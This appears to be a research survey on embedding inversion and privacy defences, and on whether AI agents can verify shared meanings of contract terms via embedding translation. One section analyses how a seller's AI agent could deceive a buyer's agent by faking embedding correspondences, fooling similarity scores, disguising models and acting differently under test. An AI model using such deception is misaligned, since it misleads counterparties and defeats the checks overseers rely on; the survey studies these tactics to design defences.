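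Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee but reduces search quality more. Its parameter ε limits how much replacing one text with another can change the probability of any released vector. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured the effect on search with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the first ten results. Unprotected embeddings scored 0.30 to 0.73 in the main tests. With enough noise for ε = 1, the score was at most 0.011, so search was useless. The only settings that preserved search quality had ε = 32,768, which guarantees practically nothing. At those settings, at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors could still be matched to their originals.

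### Secret rotations

Rotating all stored vectors by a secret orthogonal matrix R does not reduce search quality. Since (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y, a query rotated by R retrieves the same documents as before. An attacker who doesn't know R cannot apply an ordinary inversion model, because the rotated vectors use a different coordinate system from the one the model was trained on.

But methods for unpaired translation are designed to find an unknown rotation, and the same dot products that keep search working give them what they need. The clusters and relative representations that mini-vec2vec computes depend only on distances and angles within each space, so they are the same for the rotated vectors as for the originals. If the method would find the map W for the original vectors, it finds WRᵀ for the rotated ones, given the same random choices. The translated vectors are then

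(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

exactly as if nobody had rotated them. mini-vec2vec's high accuracy should therefore survive any secret rotation. The attacker's task is even easier if they have the encoder that produced the vectors, since R is then the only difference between the two spaces. A secret rotation protects the data only if the attacker has too few vectors, cannot find similar text, or faces a cloud symmetric enough to hide the orientation.

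Kurilenko tested whether a secret rotation protects embeddings from an attacker who knows some true pairs, using vectors of 192 numbers and 10,000 candidate documents. A Procrustes fit ranked the right document first 0.5% of the time with 10 pairs, 72% with 50, and 100% with 100, although recovering the rotation itself took about 192 pairs. If the private documents also appear in a public or leaked collection, the attacker can look up the full text without inverting the embeddings. With 100 pairs, this lookup found the exact paragraph among 100,500 candidates 99.8% of the time. Kurilenko did not test unpaired translation against the single rotation, so the argument above is the better guide to that threat.

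SHARD, Kurilenko's own system, leaves a short part of each vector unrotated for a rough first search. It groups the documents by that part and rotates the rest with a different secret matrix for each group, so known pairs from one group reveal little about the others. An attacker needed 32 pairs scattered across the collection to identify 90% of the documents from their rotated parts when there was one group, and 8,192 pairs when there were 256 groups. Search quality fell by at most 0.009.

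In a test with Vec2Text on GTR embeddings, SHARD reduced the overlap between the recovered and original words from 0.665 to 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight known pairs, an attacker could recover much of the lost overlap when the unrotated part was long. SHARD also preserves the geometry of the unrotated part and of the vectors within each group, which leaves some structure for an unpaired method to use. Even after all the secret matrices were changed, an attacker could still link old and new versions of the same record, because the unrotated part and the length of the rest stayed the same.

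### Models that compute on rotated vectors

A secret rotation can also protect prompts sent to a language model. In split inference, the user's device turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors to a server, which runs most of the model. The server can often recover the tokens by looking up the nearest entries in the model's public token table. Rotating the vectors would prevent this lookup, but an ordinary model would then compute the wrong result.

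Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, solve this by rotating the model's weights to match. If a layer multiplies its input by W, and the user rotates that input by U, the server instead uses

Ŵ = OWUᵀ

where O is a second secret rotation. Then Ŵ(Ux) = OWUᵀUx = O(Wx), which is the correct output in rotated form. The other parts of the network need similar adjustments, and the normalisation layers must treat all directions alike. The resulting model is equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

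Without rotation, nearest-neighbour lookup on four small language models placed the correct token among its top ten guesses 17% to 39% of the time. With rotation, the strongest attack tested did so at most 1.3% of the time. Rotation changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 2% after training from scratch. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, it raised perplexity by at most 0.4% and sometimes lowered it.

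The low recovery rates also depend on fine-tuning the model and keeping the new token table private. Without that step, vector lengths alone identified almost every token, because rotation preserves them. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the server can also see the distances between vectors, but their attacks used only lengths and the model's weights. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which aligns vocabularies using such distances, would be an obvious next test.

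### Restricting access

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same access controls and deletion rules as the texts they came from. They did not test this, but it addresses every attack above that starts from a stolen database. Restricting access to the encoder is weaker because it hinders attacks that need to query the encoder, such as ZSInvert, but does not affect translation.

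Encryption can protect vectors while a server searches them, but the amount of computation depends on which vectors are encrypted. Kurilenko encrypts only the query and leaves the stored vectors rotated but unencrypted. Comparing one query with 128 preselected documents took 2.4 to 3.0 seconds in typical runs on a desktop computer. Encrypting the documents as well would hide their geometry from the server, but Kurilenko considers this too computationally demanding for searching a million documents.

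## Could a strategic agent shape its embeddings to fake a correspondence?

An AI agent that trades for someone may gain by seeming to use words the way its trading partner does. For example, a seller's agent can list worn goods as "refurbished" and profit as long as the buyer's agent believes they both mean the same thing by the word. If the buyer's agent checks this by comparing embeddings, the seller's agent has a reason to present embeddings that will pass the check.

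Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent fakes a correspondence between embedding spaces. Related evidence covers agents that misreport other things, similarity scores that researchers deliberately changed, and attacks on word translation and image search. We can only infer how far this evidence applies to an agent's embeddings.

### Agents that misreport

Language-model agents sometimes misreport when it benefits them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates markets in which a fixed rule assigns places based on participants' reported preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which participants can exploit by misstating their preferences, agents with full information appeared to do so strategically. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off.

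*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closer parallel. One agent knew the value of every cell on a map and reported these values to a second agent, which could not check them. The first agent was rewarded for both joint success and its own advantage. It mostly reported 2s as 1s and 1s as 2s, which steered the second agent away from the best cells, and it avoided larger, less believable distortions. The equivalent with embeddings would be to swap two terms that lie close together.

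### What the agent hands over

A list of vectors is the weakest evidence an agent can give, because the agent can run its vocabulary through a public encoder, submit the result, and make its decisions with a different model. The vectors show only that the agent had access to a good encoder. Analyzing them cannot expose the substitution, because they are genuine outputs of that encoder and will translate as well as its outputs always do.

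Even if the other side can query the agent with inputs of its choice, including terms the agent did not expect, the agent can fake a correspondence by forwarding every query to the same public encoder.

An agent can also commit to its weights by publishing a hash, a short string computed from them. Finding different weights with the same hash is practically impossible, so the agent cannot change its model later undetected. If it reveals the weights, the other side can run the encoder itself. To cheat, the agent must then build the false correspondence into the committed encoder, or leave the encoder unmanipulated and hide the deception in whatever uses its output.

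### Swapping two neighbouring terms

Suppose both agents' encoders place five terms at the same points: "refurbished" at (0, 0), "used" at (1, 0), "new" at (0, 3), "invoice" at (8, 6) and "payment" at (6, 8). Before submitting its vectors, the seller's agent swaps those of "refurbished" and "used". The table compares this with swapping those of "refurbished" and "invoice".

| Distance from "refurbished" to | True | Swapped with "used" | Swapped with "invoice" |
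|---|---|---|---|
| used | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.22 |
| new | 3.00 | 3.16 | 8.54 |
| invoice | 10.00 | 9.22 | 10.00 |
| payment | 10.00 | 9.43 | 2.83 |

The squared changes over all ordered pairs of terms sum to 3.8 for the neighbouring swap and 599 for the distant one. CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two models' similarity patterns are, falls from 1 to 0.99 for the neighbouring swap and to 0.03 for the distant one.

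In a large vocabulary, CKA would not detect even the distant swap, because the swap lowers it by far less than the normal difference between two honest encoders. For example, with 10,000 unit vectors spread evenly over 100 dimensions, exchanging two perpendicular vectors lowers CKA by about 0.0004, and exchanging two with a cosine of 0.95 lowers it by about 0.00002.

The buyer's agent can run a better check by translating the terms that matter to it. If the seller's "refurbished" translates to the buyer's "used", the translation is wrong. But translations also confuse near-synonyms when both agents are honest, so the seller's agent can pass off a deliberate swap as an ordinary error.

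### Lowering a similarity score

CKA can also change drastically while a model's behaviour stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a trained network's representations of 10,000 images and moved one image's vector in the copy steadily further away. The CKA between the original and the copy fell towards zero, although all the other vectors were identical.

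They also prove what the score tends to. For n centred vectors, the limit is

(‖x‖² / average ‖xᵢ‖²) · √d / (n − 1)

where x is the original position of the moved vector and d is the effective number of dimensions, which is smaller when a few directions contain most of the variation. For a vector of average length, with n = 10,000 and d = 100, the limit is 0.001. The outlier eventually dominates the copy's table of dot products, and the agreement among the other items no longer counts. If the next layer ignores the direction of the shift, the network's output doesn't change at all. Scaling every vector to length 1 largely prevents this, because no vector can then move further than 2.

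Duplicated features have a similar effect. Imagine two networks that use the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance. One network stores M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other network does the reverse. The next layer can divide its weights among the copies, so both networks can compute the same function. If K₁ and K₂ are the features' own tables of dot products, the networks' tables are MK₁ + K₂ and K₁ + MK₂, and

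CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

With 10 copies the score is 0.20, and with 100 it is 0.02. Removing the duplicates restores it to 1.

A low score is poor evidence of bad faith, since an honest agent could get one by accident. Lowering a score on purpose mainly helps someone who wants to hide a resemblance, such as a company that has copied a competitor's model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that attackers can defeat most existing fingerprints (tests for recognising a particular model) without making the model much less useful.

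### Raising a similarity score

To fake a correspondence, an agent would need a high similarity score without real agreement. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) show that this is possible in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random noise and adjusted it to maximise its similarity to recordings of monkeys' brain activity, as scored by a chosen measure. On one of the five datasets, the score on one such measure, CKA, came close to its maximum of 1, although the optimised data still revealed less about the monkey's task than the real recordings did.

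CKA allows this because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, replacing the second with noise leaves CKA at about 0.99 (0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²)). A related score based on the Procrustes fit drops to 0.90. The difference between "refurbished" and "used" could easily lie in such a minor direction. Cloos and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on one dataset and found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score, so a Procrustes score should be harder to fake.

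CKA can miss damage for the same reason. In one experiment in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), interpolation irreversibly destroyed information in a network's image features. The measured error rose from 0 to 0.236, while CKA never fell below 0.998.

Davari and colleagues also deliberately raised CKA, but between layers of one network. They retrained an image classifier to make all its layers look alike, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the last hidden layer, some images of a single class had moved far from all the others. If the same items are extreme outliers in two spaces, they dominate both tables of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the other items are arranged. An agent controls only its own space, so it could use this trick only if it also influenced which items the test includes.

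The choice of inputs can change how similar two models appear, even when nobody alters either model. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, used CKA on 200 texts at a time to compare the language model Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models. The scores were 0.19 to 0.24 on one dataset and 0.59 to 0.68 on another. With a different fingerprint, they searched for an input that would make two unrelated models look alike, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95%.

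Too few items can also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that when features greatly outnumber samples, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. For two independent sets of n random Gaussian vectors with p coordinates each, standard CKA is roughly p/(p + n). In 768 dimensions, that gives 0.88 for 100 items and 0.07 for 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses an unbiased version of CKA, which removes this inflation.

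### Planted text, artificial hubs and disguised models

The closest thing to a direct experiment is an attack on word translation. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) added text to the English Wikipedia before training word vectors on it, so that an invented word would end up next to a chosen English word and be translated the same way. They did not tamper with the translator, a MUSE map fitted on 5,000 known word pairs. When the map translated the chosen word correctly, it gave the invented word the same translation in 72% of cases for Spanish, 58% for Italian and 51% for German.

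An agent's developer has more power than these attackers, because the developer chooses all the training text. But the experiment used an invented word with no established neighbours, and a common word should be harder to move. The experiment also used an old type of embedding, with one fixed vector per word, so the success rates may not carry over to modern text encoders.

A dishonest agent could also turn one of its terms into a hub, a vector that is the nearest neighbour of many others. A vague contract term would then appear to match whatever the other agent looked up. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) slightly altered images so that a search system would return them for unrelated captions. On average, an altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

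These general hubs are easy to notice. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) says that artificial hubs typically appear in the results of 20% to 50% of searches, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents. A correction similar in purpose to CSLS also stopped the general hubs from ranking first. But it did little against hubs aimed at one group of related captions, which still ranked first for 95% of those captions. An agent that wanted to falsify a few related terms would need only one of these narrower hubs.

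Tests of a model's identity show how well a disguise can work. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained small language models to pass as larger ones. The table gives the pass rates for Google's Gemma models, in per cent.

| Fingerprint test | Small model | Small model in disguise | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special identifying questions | 12 | 95 | 92 |
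| Classifier of writing style | 7 | 59 | 99 |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | 7 | 23 | 100 |

The disguised model had learned to resemble the large model on the properties the fingerprints measured, but it was no more capable than before. It scored 38% on a test of general knowledge, the same as the undisguised small model, while the large model scored 59%.

### Choosing probes after the agent has committed

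An agent that knows the probes in advance can give honest vectors for them and false ones for all other terms, so the other side should choose the probes only after the agent has committed to its vectors. The agent publishes a hash of its table, the other side names some terms, and the agent reveals their vectors. A hash tree, which combines the hashes of individual entries step by step into one, lets the agent prove that each revealed vector was in the table without revealing the others.

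This stops the agent from changing its answers, but a table that was false from the start will still match its hash. Random probes are also unlikely to hit one swapped pair in a large vocabulary. The probes should include every term that money or safety depends on, along with its nearest neighbours, because a careful cheat would swap the term with one of them.

The disguised models were also prepared without the exact test questions, based only on what kind of questions to expect. Zhang, Li and Wang prove, for a single layer, that a small adjustment can closely imitate another model on inputs that vary in only a few directions. Varied probes are therefore harder to prepare for than many versions of the same question.

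The party that chooses the probes can also cheat, as the *SELF* results show. A fair procedure would draw the probes at random from an agreed pool. To keep either side from controlling the draw, each can commit to a secret random number before both reveal their numbers and combine them.

### Comparing with several reference encoders

Comparing an agent's vectors with several encoders instead of one makes it harder for the agent to fake a correspondence. The experiments on artificial hubs give some idea of how much this helps. Images designed without access to the target encoder ranked first for about 76% of captions on two encoders, but for at most 0.2% on two others. The two vulnerable encoders had almost identical search accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests they are close relatives. Reference encoders should therefore come from different families.

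Comparing the agent's vectors with those of several reference encoders can also help separate a swap from a chance error. Suppose each of five reference encoders has a 10% chance of confusing "refurbished" with "used". If their errors were independent, all five would make this mistake only once in 100,000 cases. But all five comparisons use the agent's vectors, so an innocent quirk in its encoder could make them fail together. Unanimous disagreement therefore shows that the agent's vectors are unusual, but not that anyone falsified them. And if the agent has borrowed a public encoder's vectors, the comparisons will show nothing unusual.

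### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can in principle show that a particular model produced a particular vector. The agent publishes a hash of the weights. For each input x, it supplies the output y and a short proof that a model with that hash turns x into y. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which limits how large the model can practically be.

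Such a proof would prevent an agent from committing to one encoder and answering with another, but it would not show that the committed encoder influences the agent's decisions. The seller's agent could commit to a public encoder, prove that every vector came from it, and set its prices with a separate model.

The buyer could demand a proof of the whole process instead. Let E be the encoder and g the part of the agent that turns an embedding into a decision, so that the agent's decision on x is g(E(x)). Even this does not settle what the embeddings mean to the agent. Take any invertible map s of the embedding space, such as one that exchanges the regions around "refurbished" and "used". Replace E with s∘E, and g with g∘s⁻¹. Then

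g(s⁻¹(s(E(x)))) = g(E(x))

and every decision is the same as before, although the embeddings now look different. An agent whose own encoder puts worn goods among the refurbished ones can therefore display corrected embeddings and undo the correction before it decides. The proof would be valid, and the geometry would match the buyer's. Klabunde and colleagues reach the same conclusion about similarity measures in general, that models with similar representations need not behave alike, and models that behave alike need not have similar representations.

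If the agent reveals its weights, the buyer can test the connection between embeddings and decisions. The buyer can replace the embedding of a refurbished laptop with that of a used one, pass the result to g, and see whether the price changes as it should. If the price stays the same, the embedding does not determine it. If the price changes correctly, this confirms the link only for the cases tested.

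A simpler test, which doesn't use the embeddings, is for the buyer to describe some worn laptops and see whether the agent offers them as refurbished. The cryptographic proof is more useful here, because it can guarantee that the same model will handle the real orders. But a model that can recognise a test may still behave differently when the order is real.

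## Could two agents use an embedding translation to verify that their terms correspond?

Agents that work for different companies can exchange correctly formatted messages about "delivery" and still mean different events by it. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols for communication between agents. Most specify how messages travel and how they are formatted, but few provide a way to clarify or check what the messages mean. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to connect models with tools, provides no way to do either.

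Embedding translation might help, since it lets agents that use different encoders compare their terms. Nobody seems to have published a test of this use, but evidence exists on several of the steps and on the alternatives.

### A procedure for two contracting agents

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are about to sign a supply contract with 40 defined terms. They could compare their terms as follows:

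1. For each term, each agent collects about 20 passages in which its own side has used the term, such as old orders, complaints and internal rules. It embeds the passages and averages the vectors.
2. Both agents embed the same few thousand public sentences about trade. They fit a Procrustes map to most of these pairs and keep the rest as probe pairs.
3. The seller's agent translates its 40 vectors into the buyer's space. Both sides add vectors for related terms that are not in the contract, such as "dispatch", "receipt" and "acceptance", so that each term has plausible wrong matches to beat.
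4. A term passes if the two sides' vectors for it are mutual nearest neighbours and their cosine exceeds that of the runner-up by a minimum margin.
5. The agents refer every other term to a different check, such as deciding test cases or comparing written definitions.

The passages in step 1 must come from each side's own records. If both agents embedded the same text, such as the contract's definition of "delivery", a match would show only that the map works.

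Cooperating agents can create the known pairs in step 2 themselves, so they would need unpaired translation only if one side had nothing but stored vectors from a discontinued encoder.

To choose the margin in step 4, the agents need some terms they know match and some they know differ. Known mismatches are harder to find, but passages from two companies with a documented disagreement about a term would work. The agents can then choose a margin that few known mismatches pass.

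### "Delivery" as dispatch or as receipt

Suppose the contract requires delivery by 30 June and payment 30 days after delivery. The seller's agent counts goods as delivered when a carrier collects them, but the buyer's agent counts them as delivered when they reach the buyer's warehouse. Both senses are common in trade. In the standard trade terms called Incoterms, FCA places delivery at the handover to the carrier and DAP places it at the agreed destination.

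A shipment leaves on 28 June and arrives on 3 July. The seller considers delivery on time and payment due on 28 July, while the buyer considers delivery three days late and payment due on 2 August. If the goods instead burn in transit on 1 July, and the contract passes the risk of loss to the buyer on delivery, each side will expect the other to bear the loss.

The two embeddings of "delivery" may still be close, because both companies' records will contain sentences like "delivery is due by Friday" and "we apologise for the late delivery", which fit either sense. The difference shows only in passages that distinguish delivery from dispatch or arrival, and if one passage in 20 does so, those passages make up 5% of the average. Suppose the seller's translated vector has a cosine of 0.78 with the buyer's "delivery", 0.71 with "dispatch" and 0.69 with "receipt". The match with "delivery" leads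 by 0.07, so the term passes a check that requires a margin of at least 0.05.

A pass is evidence that both sides use the term in similar contexts. It does not show that they would classify every case alike.

Embeddings often fail to reflect such differences even when the text states them explicitly. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested more than 20 encoders on 17,796 sets of three statements: an original, a paraphrase and a contradiction in similar words. For instance, one original made an online gaming account a subclass of an online account, and the contradiction made it a subclass of an agent. An encoder was correct if it placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the contradiction, so guessing would score 50%.

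| Encoder | All sets | Contradiction worded almost like the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (best) | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| MPNET-base | 63.6% | 42.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 38.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (worst) | 21.7% | 13.5% |

Many encoders did worse than guessing on the harder sets, apparently because they relied on the wording. These tests compared vectors within one encoder, so a translation between two encoders would add its own errors. Fine-tuning raised MPNET-base to 98.9% on all sets, but Babaei Giglou and colleagues found that this hardly improved concept matching between real databases.

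### The chance that all 40 terms are right

Even a small error rate per term matters when a contract has many terms. If a contract has 40 terms, the procedure gives the correct result for each with probability a, and the errors are independent, then all 40 results are correct with probability a⁴⁰.

| Accuracy per term | Expected errors | All 40 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
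| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

The errors may not be independent, since a bad map can mistranslate many terms at once. If they aren't, the chance that every term is translated correctly, given 98% accuracy per term, could be anywhere from 20% (if no two errors occur together) to 98% (if all the terms fail together or not at all).

If errors are independent, a 95% chance of getting all 40 terms right requires an accuracy of about 99.87% per term. By the probe-pair calculation in an earlier section, establishing such a low error rate would take about 2,300 probes without a mistake. Those probes would have to resemble contract terms, and somebody would have to know the correct verdict on each.

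### Agents that exchange hidden states

Language-model agents normally send each other text, but in latent communication one agent passes some of its internal vectors directly to another. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Procrustes fit. It fits a rotation from the sender's final-layer vectors for the last 64 tokens of its message to the vectors the model uses when it reads the same tokens as input. It then adjusts the lengths of the rotated vectors, moves each one 30% of the way towards the nearest real token, and places the result in front of the receiver's prompt.

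StateBridge was tested with chains of four agents on mathematics, programming, and general and medical questions. It had the best or joint best score for 22 of 26 combinations of model and task, and its average score was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative. Replacing the aligned vectors with random noise reduced the average for one model from 82.4% to 48.8%, so the receiver was clearly using the aligned vectors.

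This is still weak evidence about agents from different companies. All four agents in a chain had the same weights, so the rotation connected a model's output side to its own input side. The scores also measure only whether the final answer was right, and two agents can get every answer right while using a term differently if no question depends on the difference.

Peng and colleagues came closest to checking the content of the vectors in a single example, where they asked the receiver to restate a medical plan from the vectors alone. It recovered the diagnosis but replaced the plan's "flat nails" with "koilonychia", a more specific medical term. They treat this as a sign that the vectors carry extra information. In a contract, replacing a term with a narrower one could change an obligation.

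*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on latent communication. Twelve of them assume that the agents run the same model, and only two connect different architectures. Liu recommends text where agents belong to different organisations or people need to review the messages, and would treat a purely latent channel between parties that do not trust each other as "an untrusted binary interface". Liu also calls for benchmarks that test separately whether a latent message agrees with the visible text sent with it. More recent work still concentrates on performance. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) reports accuracy, the amount of text generated and running time.

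### Semantic channel equalization

Communications engineers have a similar problem with devices that transmit embeddings, rather than full images or recordings, by radio. Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* that a transmitter and a receiver from different manufacturers cannot be trained together, so the receiver may misread the vectors. Semantic channel equalization adds a translation T between the two.

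Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, describe two ways to measure its success. Let E₁ and D₁ be the transmitter's encoder and decoder, and E₂ and D₂ the receiver's. For an input x, the first measure is the distance between the translated vector and the receiver's own:

‖T(E₁(x)) − E₂(x)‖²

The second asks whether the receiver makes the same decision from both vectors:

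D₂(T(E₁(x))) = D₂(E₂(x))

A decoder tolerates some error in its input, so an imperfect translation can still pass the second test, which is usually enough for a radio link.

The second test is closer to what the contracting agents need, but it uses only the receiver's decoder. Let x be the shipment in transit on 30 June. The buyer's decoder could return "not delivered" for both vectors, and the translation would pass, while the seller's own decoder returned "delivered". To find out whether the two sides agree, one has to compare their own decisions:

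D₁(E₁(x)) = D₂(E₂(x))

This comparison needs no translation at all.

Recent work in this field, such as the benchmark *SEMASIA* (2026), also measures vector quality and task success. The supervised method in *Over-the-Air Semantic Alignment via Dual Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* (2026) learns its map from "semantic pilots", inputs that both devices have encoded. These pilots serve the same purpose as the public sentences in step 2.

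### Ontology matching

An ontology is a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. Ontology matching looks for entries in two catalogues that refer to the same concept, so it directly tests whether terms correspond. The field has held a yearly evaluation, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), since 2004. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participants, according to *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (2025). Organisers compare each system's matches with a reference list and score precision (the share of proposed matches that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the system found).

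In *OntoAligner-Ensemble*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues (2026) ran five matchers on eight tests. In one test, systems match 2,743 concepts of mouse anatomy with 3,304 of human anatomy, and 1,516 of the about nine million possible pairs are on the reference list. Three of the five matchers use text embeddings only to shortlist candidates, and a language model then decides. Combining several matchers by vote generally gave a better balance of precision and recall than using one.

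How well the embeddings do their part depends on the subject. *AgentMap* (2026) describes a system that looks for equivalent concepts and also for broader and narrower ones. Switching from OpenAI's embeddings to an open model, SBERT, reduced its accuracy by these proportions:

| Subject | Equivalent concepts | Broader or narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body | 21.0% | 6.9% |
| Drugs | 0.6% | 52.3% |

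On a test about food, SBERT did better overall than OpenAI's embeddings. A margin the contracting agents chose for shipping terms could therefore be wrong for insurance terms, and good results on equivalent terms would not show that the embeddings can distinguish a term from a narrower one.

High scores in ontology matching can also come from easy cases. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2025) describes many of the anatomy matches as trivial because simply comparing names finds them. The organisers therefore report a separate recall figure for concepts whose names differ. In a contract, both sides already use the same name, so a matcher that paired "delivery" with "delivery" would normally get credit even if the two companies meant different things by it.

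### Deciding the same cases

The most direct test of a shared term is to give both agents the same cases. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for this in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*. Both agents judge whether a term applies to each event in a series, answering yes, no or neither. The protocol counts the contradictions among the events on which both answer yes or no. It certifies the term if the Wilson upper confidence bound on the contradiction rate is below a chosen threshold. The agents then use only certified terms for important decisions.

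If there are no contradictions, the Wilson bound is

z² / (k + z²)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To bring it below 5%, a term needs at least 52 cases without a contradiction, or 2,080 for all 40 terms. A limit of 0.1% would take about 2,700 cases per term. The bound is also slightly too generous for so few cases. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% would get through 52 of them without a contradiction 6.9% of the time.

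Schoenegger and colleagues tried the protocol on two copies of a small Qwen language model that they had fine-tuned to moderate content by different standards. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the agents to these two reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the test used only 50 new events, so the lower figure probably represents one or two contradictions. The restriction also meant the agents could no longer use "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate".

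Their protocol assumes that agents answer honestly, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. It also certifies terms one at a time, but two agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk".

A random sample of cases can miss a rare but expensive disagreement. Suppose 1% of orders are in transit on the deadline, and the buyer and seller disagree about "delivery" only for those orders. The chance that 52 random orders include none of them is 59%. It would be better to look for such cases deliberately.

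Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, show how to do this for legal rules. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions across the trees, and a logic solver then searched for every combination of answers on which two trees reached opposite results. If the seller's rule were "a carrier has collected the goods" and the buyer's were "a carrier has collected the goods and the buyer has received them", the solver would return the case where a carrier has collected the goods but the buyer has not received them.

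The method was also used to test whether matching terms lead to matching decisions. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough matching conditions for a useful comparison, about half disagreed on at least one combination of conditions. The share of conditions that matched had almost no correlation with the number of disagreements (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). Even in the quarter of pairs with the best-matched conditions, 58% disagreed on at least one combination.

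One disagreement was over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits software that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four models' trees classified it as prohibited and four as allowed, because they interpreted an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about this exception.

These results test embeddings only indirectly, because Vernie and Grabmair used a language model to match the terms after finding embedding similarity inadequate in pilot experiments. They could check whether the model's matches were consistent but not whether they were correct, and some of the disagreements may involve combinations that never occur in practice. Still, the results make it risky to infer from matching terms that the decisions will be the same.

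### Comparison with written definitions

A written definition would settle the "delivery" example in one sentence: "Delivery takes place when the buyer signs for the goods at its warehouse." Writing one takes little effort, and a court can read it. But all nine models in Vernie and Grabmair's experiment were given the same legal text, and they still produced rules with different results. The parties can also disagree about the terms used in the definition, such as whether a neighbour's signature counts.

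| | Translation | Deciding the same cases | Written definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for 40 terms | about 800 passages per side, plus one map | 2,080 cases for a 5% limit | drafting and reviewing 40 definitions |
| What each side reveals | vectors, from which others may recover private text | how it decides | the wording of its rules |
| Coverage | every term, but mainly its typical use | the cases tested and others like them | every case, as each side interprets the words |

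Translation has less of a privacy advantage over test cases than it may seem to. The vectors in step 1 come from a company's own records and can reveal private text, although averaging 20 passages should hide some of the detail. Test cases can be fictional, so they need not expose customer data, but the answers show how an agent applies its rules.

### A screen for large vocabularies

With only 40 terms, the parties could write definitions for all of them and test the most important ones on cases, so translation would save little work. Translation is more useful when two companies have thousands of terms, particularly if they use different names or languages for the same things.

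Suppose the companies share 1,000 terms, 20 of which have different meanings, and the procedure flags 80% of the mismatched terms and 5% of the others. Reviewers would then examine 65 terms instead of 1,000 and find 16 of the 20 mismatches. The other four would remain among the 935 terms that passed, and a contract using 40 of those terms, chosen at random, would have about a 16% chance of including at least one mismatch. The assumed 80% is also optimistic for terms like "delivery", whose two senses occur in much the same sentences.

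A company that treated a passed check as proof of shared meaning would be most at risk on those terms. The other party would also have a reason to supply misleading vectors. The agents should therefore compare decisions on borderline cases for any term that determines payment, liability or safety, even if the embeddings match.

Translation could also help after the contract is signed, when one side updates its model. In a simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues changed one agent's use of a term after certification. Disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then returned to about 2% after a new round of cases removed the changed term. To avoid running thousands of cases after every update, the updated agent could embed its old and recent uses of each term with the same encoder and retest the terms that moved most. This needs no translation. If the update also replaced the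 encoder, the agent could embed the old passages again with the new one. If only the old vectors survive, it would need to translate between the two spaces.
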